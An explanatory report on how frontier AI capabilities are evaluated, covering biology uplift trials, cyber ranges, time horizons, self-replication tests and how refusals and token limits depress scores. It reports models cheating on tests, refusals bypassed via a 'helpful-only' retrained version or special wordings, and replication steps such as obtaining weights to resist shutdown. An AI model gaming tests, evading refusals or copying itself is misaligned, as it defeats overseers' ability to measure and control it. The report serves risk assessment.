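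The groups were small, and the conditions varied. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. They had four days to complete their 16 hours of work, while the later groups had three. Differences of about one mistake could easily be due to chance or to the schedule. Even with perfect instructions, the biologists would still have to carry out a procedure that Anthropic considers difficult for experts.

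Anthropic tried a different comparison with Mythos 5.1. It asked five teams to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Because every team had AI, the exercise did not measure how much AI helped, but it does suggest that a model can make up for some missing specialist knowledge. The specialists were still better at noticing technical problems that the model had not mentioned.

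### Why the written and practical results differ

Models outscore experts on test questions and help novices considerably with tasks on paper, but their benefit in the laboratory is small or uncertain. This may be because laboratory work needs practical skills that a chatbot cannot easily teach. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. Experts who write and answer test questions already have those skills, so the tests don't measure how much a beginner would struggle without them.

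But practical skill can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most on this task. AI users had more trouble with a task that involved working out which genetic material and supplies to use. The models often gave wrong answers there, and the AI group asked for the correct materials no more often than the internet group did, so bad information accounts for part of the shortfall.

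Users may also fail to use a model well. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that AI models alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. The novices often checked the models' answers but didn't know enough to recognise which were right. Anthropic's experts similarly found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its mistakes more often. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A better interface or more training might help. But Zhang and colleagues' participants gained a lot despite using the models poorly, so poor use can't fully explain why the two trials' results differed so much.

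The age of the models cannot explain the difference either, because both trials used models from around mid-2025. Age does matter when applying the laboratory results to the models available in December 2026. Newer models may make fewer of the factual mistakes that held participants back, and users may now be better at asking for help. A trial that takes two months to run and six more to publish will always cover models that companies have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

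Finally, the laboratory trial may have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Forecasters expected 12% and 27%. Only about 6% of each group finished, so the trial had a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, the researchers would probably have found no significant difference.

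The trial's low statistical power seems the most important reason not to conclude that AI was useless in the laboratory, particularly since more of the AI group reached each intermediate step in nearly every case. But the trial is evidence against a very large effect. If models from 2025 had made beginners five times as likely to succeed on a typical laboratory task, the combined results would almost certainly have shown it. The question tests alone gave no reason to expect that the effect would be limited in this way.

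Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. AI might help with some of those steps, but each also gives a beginner another chance to fail. All of these uplift studies were about biology. For chemistry, the public evidence consists mainly of question tests and the opinions of a few experts. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four.

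### Why developers say they cannot rule out high risk

In 2025, developers began to add protections to some models without having shown that those models were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It called this a precautionary decision. In July, OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent, its first product to receive a "high" rating in biology. According to Fortune (2025), this rating is for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. But OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do so.

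Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous if it multiplies a beginner's chance of success by at least *r*. A trial rules out this danger if its whole confidence interval for that multiple is below *r*, and demonstrates it if the whole interval is above *r*. If *r* is inside the interval, the trial does neither. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task was 0.74 to 2.62. If *r* were 3, their trial would have ruled out the danger for that kind of user and those models, but if *r* were 2, it would have neither ruled it out nor demonstrated it. The trial did not show that AI helped at all, because the interval includes 1.

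In practice, companies have no agreed value of *r* and don't base their decisions on one trial. Once models outperformed experts on question tests, companies could no longer use low scores as reassurance, but the high scores still didn't show that a beginner could make a weapon. "Cannot rule out" describes this situation accurately and is a sensible basis for action, because waiting for proof of a biological weapon risk could mean waiting for a catastrophe. A filter that turns out to be unnecessary does much less harm, although it inconveniences legitimate researchers.

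The drawback is that a company may stop trying to find out how dangerous its models are. Anthropic still says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for helping people with basic training, and treats the model as if it does. It also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections for that threshold are already in place. This saves the company time, but it gives outsiders less information about how much would go wrong if the protections failed.

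A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may also later confirm it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, states that the model meets that threshold. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rated Astra high but not critical. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* describes the evidence for the high rating as clear, a stronger statement than OpenAI made about ChatGPT agent a year earlier.

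For the most serious biological risks, companies still claim they can rule danger out. Anthropic has a second threshold for models that could help well-resourced teams develop new kinds of weapon. In April 2026, it defined this as the ability to "significantly help" such teams, and admitted that on a very literal reading many models already met the definition by making people more productive. By September, it had changed the definition to a model that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. The new definition is easier to test against, but harder to meet than the old one read literally.

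Anthropic has judged, with decreasing confidence, that none of its models crosses this second threshold. In June 2026, it called the decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, its case that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold depended largely on experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help. The biologists gave the model a median rating of two out of four for usefulness, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time. They found that it rarely produced new ideas and played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a four, the rating for help comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

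In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside group agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected that it relied too much on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten people. The reviewers also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model on an automated design test, because the human competitors had an estimated 2 to 10 times more resources. This is a general problem in testing agents, since a larger computing budget can affect scores. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, though it had sought outside reviews in other areas. Independent assessment matters more when a developer claims that a model is below a threshold than when it adds protections as a precaution. If a few experts overlooked an important ability, the claim would be wrong, but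 the protections would still be in place.

### Coding agents and biological tools

The results of uplift studies depend partly on how well people use the model, but AI agents can now do some of the work themselves. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test that compared agents with PhD biologists who had at least two years of programming experience on some of the computer-based steps in assembling viral DNA. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results where the task required creativity. An attacker who can give such steps to an agent no longer needs to know how to do them, although someone still has to do the laboratory work.

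Agents could also make specialised biological software easier to obtain. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers used to divide AI risks into two groups. Chatbots could make existing knowledge available to novices, while biological models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, could let experts do things that were previously impossible. A novice might not have been able to run a biological model, let alone build one. Coding agents weaken this division because they could help people modify such tools or build harmful ones.

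Giving a dangerous biological model only to approved researchers may not keep it from attackers, because scientists normally publish how they built a model and a capable agent might be able to recreate it from the description. In October 2026, UK AISI reported a test of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and considered what this meant for access controls. On the same day, it published a study of filtering dangerous data out of the training data for protein models. The filtering worked but could be vulnerable to further training.

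The rebuilding test measures a different kind of uplift from the laboratory trial. A multiple-choice score would not reveal whether an agent can give a beginner a working tool, and the beginner does not need good laboratory technique to get one. If agents can reliably rebuild tools for beginners, restricting access to a tool will give little protection once its developers have published their methods. If agents succeed only with an expert's help, the restriction still keeps the tool from beginners, but not from the well-resourced teams that Anthropic's second threshold is meant to cover.

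## Timed tasks and simulated networks for autonomous agents

Testers measure what an AI agent can do without human help by giving it a computer and a goal and checking whether it reaches the goal. Most of these tests involve hacking or programming, because software can usually check the result. In 2025, the best models could complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person up to about two hours. By November 2026, that limit had risen to about a working week, and two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network that AISI had built.

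### How an agent test works

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a file or run a program by itself. Testers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and sends back the results. For example, the model might issue a command to list files and then, based on the list, a command to open one of them. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and generate.

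The choice of scaffold can affect the score, so a score describes a model and a scaffold together. The AI company Prime Intellect entered 18 models in a contest in which people try to train a small language model to a set standard with as little training as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap between the starting point and the human record with one scaffold and 46% with another.

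The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop its actions from affecting anything outside. Testers can reset the sandbox so that every run starts from the same state. They also need a scoring rule that turns the outcome of each run into a number. In many security puzzles, they hide a short piece of text called a flag, and the agent succeeds if it finds and submits it. In programming tasks, hidden checks show whether the agent's code works.

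Agents don't behave the same way each time, so testers repeat each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR first tries out the scaffold on a small set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then gives the agent six attempts at each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in total. If METR adjusted the scaffold on the tasks it scored, the results would partly reflect that preparation. People then review any runs in which the agent may have exploited a fault in the test. The process takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside testers now get before a release.

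Repeated runs also show whether trying again would help. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on each task, it would have failed all six attempts on only one task in 64. Its average of about 50% therefore mostly reflected which tasks it could do, and more attempts would probably not have helped on many of the tasks it failed.

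### From puzzles to simulated networks

AISI began testing models' hacking abilities in 2023 by asking chatbots questions. It then moved to capture-the-flag puzzles, with difficulty levels ranging from those suited to a technical person without security training to those suited to an expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level.

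Each puzzle tests one skill. A real attacker may have to take dozens of steps across several machines, remember what they have learned and recover from mistakes. Testers measure an agent's ability to do this in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company's network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

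In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. It got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps shows progress before any model can finish, although the steps are not equally difficult.

AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the part with ordinary office technology, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed both ranges.

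These were fairly easy targets because the agents started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. In the earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for agents to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger protections and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

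| Range | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

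An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's planned twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

There were too few runs to establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at The Last Ones. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and six in ten with 26% to 88%. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a rate of at least 74%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and a model that never succeeded is much harder to attribute to chance.

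GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in a median of 15.4 hours, using $168 worth of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability.

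### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get them to do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other limitations. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

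The most important limitation is probably that the simulated networks had no defenders. A typical successful run lasted most of a day or longer, which might give an alert security team time to notice and respond. Agents penalized for being noticed might also have to work more slowly or give up some approaches.

The configuration mistake matters less for comparing the models, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still failed. But it weakens the evidence that the two Astra models could have broken into the network as AISI designed it.

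A real company could be easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy, which was small and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A larger network would give an agent more to understand, but users make mistakes and old systems often have flaws. The agents also only had to gain control of one part of the network, not steal particular documents or stay hidden for months. The safest conclusion is that these models can break into some networks that follow many good security practices but have nobody actively defending them.

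### How time horizons work

A range gives a detailed picture of one attack, but its results are hard to compare with those of other tests. In 2025, researchers at METR proposed a more general measure, the time horizon. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes.

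To estimate it, METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The logarithm makes each doubling count equally, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

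odds of success = (*H* / *t*)ᵇ

where *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are even, which means a 50% chance.

Suppose an agent gets these results:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 67% | 2 to 1 |
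| 8 hours | 33% | 1 to 2 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

The odds halve each time the task length doubles, so *b* is 1. The curve crosses 50% at four hours, which is the agent's time horizon even though none of the tasks took four hours. Some testers instead report the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, which here is one hour. If *b* were 2, the 50% horizon could still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would be two.

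A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The measure doesn't show that an agent can do any four-hour job, because METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that software can check. The people METR times are also new to the task, so they are slower than someone who already knows the project.

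The horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The safety firm Lyptus Research used the same method on hacking tasks, with ten security professionals, and got about three hours for the same model, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

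### How fast the horizons are growing

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR averages only successful attempts, so it ignores the hours people spent on tasks they never finished. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

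If every human time is too low by the same factor, every model's horizon is too low by that factor too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest workers, long tasks would seem shorter than they are and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

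The table gives several estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. If it doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/*d* in a year.

| Tasks | Models covered | Estimate from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Since 2019 | Kwa and colleagues | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Software | Late 2024 to early 2026 | AISI, using METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
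| Cyber | Since 2024 | Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Cyber | Up to November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It estimated this 80% horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on one unusual result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. In May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

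METR has also had to revise its expectations quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, predicted that the longest horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

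*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest horizons in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate would multiply it by ten in a year. The new figures rely on much longer tasks than before, and some of the human times are estimates, so "about a week" is more trustworthy than an exact number of hours. Cheating can also distort a horizon. METR (2026) got 11, 71 or more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated.

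### Tests of AI research

Developers test whether models can do AI research because a model that could replace their researchers might greatly speed up the creation of more capable, and possibly more dangerous, systems. One test with a precise target is Prime Intellect's contest, in which Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record and Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%. But Fable 5's best attempt took 8.7 days and Opus 5's took 2.9, so part of Fable 5's lead may come from having more time to experiment.

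Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. To test this skill separately, testers can have each model design experiments and draw conclusions while the same coding agent writes all the code. The model's own coding skill then has little effect on its score.

METR's latest tests suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at programming. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had a similar result when it tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

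Prime Intellect's contest has a precise target, but even experts can disagree about whether a new evaluation would be useful. Developers can't easily train a model on a skill that nobody can score automatically. It is unclear how much this matters for automating research. Today's models could already speed up research a lot if most progress comes from running many experiments with measurable results, but their weak judgement would be a bigger obstacle if progress depends mainly on choosing new directions.

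Another approach is to study a company that already uses AI in its research. METR did this at Anthropic and suggested that AI might be about doubling the company's rate of progress, Newsroom America reports. This approach avoids guessing how test scores carry over to real work, but it is hard to know how fast the company would have progressed without AI. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge the estimate for themselves.

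### Tests of self-replication

A model that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there might be very hard to shut down. Testing this on the open internet could cause the problem the test is meant to warn of, so testers divide the process into parts and simulate them. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. They cover getting money and other resources, obtaining a copy of a model's parameters, setting up the copy on another computer and keeping it running.

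The best of the five models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored above 50% in nine groups. The models could rent computers from simulated cloud companies, for example, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

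The best models' success rate on AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Success at the separate parts of replication doesn't prove that a model could do them all in sequence undetected. But these results come from models with time horizons of a few hours at most. They provide little reassurance about the models of December 2026, which are much better at long tasks and at getting into networks.

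### When models solve the test

By May 2026, AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks was saturated, meaning the best models solved nearly all of it. Only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

A saturated test can no longer separate the best models, because if two models both score 100%, one may be slightly better or far better. Estimates of the time horizon also become very uncertain, because evaluators need some failures to find where the success curve drops off. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

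Saturation also removes the evidence for an inability argument, because that argument needs a test the model fails. Before April 2026, a developer could point out that no model had completed The Last Ones. Once models had completed it, developers needed a harder test to support a claim that their model couldn't attack well-defended networks. Zero Energy could serve as that test for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for either Astra model. This doesn't show that the Astra models can attack any network.

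Harder tests take time to build and may not last long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, longer than its estimate of how long models' cyber horizon takes to double. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Timing people on very long tasks also takes a lot of labor. Three people each attempting 20 tasks of 40 hours would need 2,400 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

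Testers can still use a test that models have solved by comparing time and cost, as with the two Astra models on Zero Energy, or by limiting tokens so that models start failing again. Older tests are also useful for weaker models. AISI used its hacking tasks and ranges to estimate that the best open-weight model in mid-2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

Testers can also use real software instead of tasks with known solutions. The security company Irregular does this in its FrontierCyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Such a test won't saturate as long as the software has flaws left to find. But nobody knows how many remain, so if a model finds none, testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or the software had no flaws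 to find.

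## How tests understate what a model can do

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because of how the test was run. Researchers can find out which by changing the test and keeping the model the same. If the score rises when they remove refusals, supply better tools or allow more computing, the earlier score was too low. The increases range from almost nothing to very large. For example, when AISI raised the token limit twentyfold, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models could complete rose from about two hours to 14.

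### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this before it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss. The ordinary version refused to answer a set of written questions about creating biological threats, so it scored zero. The researchers then made a "helpful-only" version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. This version refused almost nothing and did as well as before on general science questions. After further training in biology, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20% on the questions the ordinary version had refused.

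Removing refusals doesn't raise a model's score on a test it wasn't refusing. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises, so its low scores there had other causes. Testers who can't get a helpful-only version can try wordings that get past the refusals, as OpenAI did with other companies' models, but a low score may then mean only that the wording didn't work. Testers need to contain any version securely, especially one with tools and no safeguards.

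### Prompts, tools and faulty set-ups

An agent may know how to exploit a flaw but fail because it types a command in a format its scaffold doesn't accept. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many agent tests, mistakes in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks. It also cites an analysis by Epoch AI in which better scaffolds raised the performance of leading models on a set of programming tasks by up to 20%. Testers can find such problems by reading the record of what the agent did, but not from a summary score alone.

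Better tools and larger token budgets often come together, so it helps to measure their effects separately. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares a specialised system for attacking AI agent software with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Codex succeeded on 38.4% of first attempts with its default token limit and on 46.3% with the specialised system's higher limit. The specialised system succeeded on 59.3%. The extra tokens closed about 8 points of the 21-point gap, and the other 13 came from differences between the two systems.

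An agent may fail a test because of obstacles unrelated to the skill testers want to measure, such as a website that asks it to prove it is human or a server that crashes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) suggests having people fix such problems by hand when testers want to know the most an agent could do. This is practical for a few long tasks but not for hundreds. The company running the model can also weaken it without telling the testers, for example by compressing its parameters to save money.

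### Small computing budgets

Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use, partly to save money. These limits used to make little difference to hacking scores, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help. That changed with models released from about November 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI ran some of its private hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular ran some of its own with a limit of 1,000 turns, or steps in the agent's loop. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

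The success rate in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. As a formula,

*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*(*B*₀) + *c* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀)

where *s* is the success rate, *B* is the new budget, *B*₀ is the original one, and *c* is the gain per doubling. To illustrate the stakes, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. Gaining another 5.4 points would take 100 million tokens, so each improvement costs twice as much as the one before. The pattern has to end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

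AISI then studied whether larger budgets also helped outside hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The main experiment used five of the benchmarks and six models, three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times with the same simple scaffold. For the other two benchmarks, the researchers reused earlier results from ten models on AISI's hacking puzzles and five on its simulated network, The Last Ones.

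The main experiment relaxed three common restrictions. Models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt became too long for the model to process, a summary replaced the earlier parts so the model could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, although the attempt ended if they kept giving the same one. In half of the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it learned only that the software had saved the answer.

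The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that testers typically use and the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
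| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, rose little, partly because their typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench scores hardly changed, even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, which isn't possible in a medical conversation. But McFadyen and colleagues couldn't rule out that another scaffold would have done better. The FrontierMath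 result is also uncertain because the study included only 12 of its problems, so solving one more would add 8 points.

All ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking puzzles when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores therefore still understate what they can do, even though that limit was 20 times the 2.5 million tokens AISI had used to estimate time horizons.

### Why newer models gain more

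Larger token budgets help newer models more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person about 14 hours. Across models released over the previous year, the length of tasks they could complete also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. If AISI's earlier estimate that this length doubles every 4.7 months understated the growth rate by the same amount, the true doubling time would be about three months.

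The likely reason is that long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time people took on 289 hacking and software tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each one. When a task took people twice as long, agents needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This makes little difference to an old model that would have failed those tasks anyway, but it can hide most of a new model's progress. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes a human expert 20 hours, with a limit under 30 million tokens.

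McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive generations of models. Newer models solved harder tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. They were more reliable on five of the six and needed fewer tokens on four. So progress came mostly from doing more tasks more consistently, and less from doing the same tasks with fewer tokens. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

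### Too few attempts

Even with a large budget, a test can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, using the usual 5% standard, is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%. Solving for *p* gives

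upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a model fails all *n* independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do something, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests.

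An attacker may be able to try many more times than the testers did. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt. Testers who run it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no successes at all. But an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a chance of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

of succeeding at least once.

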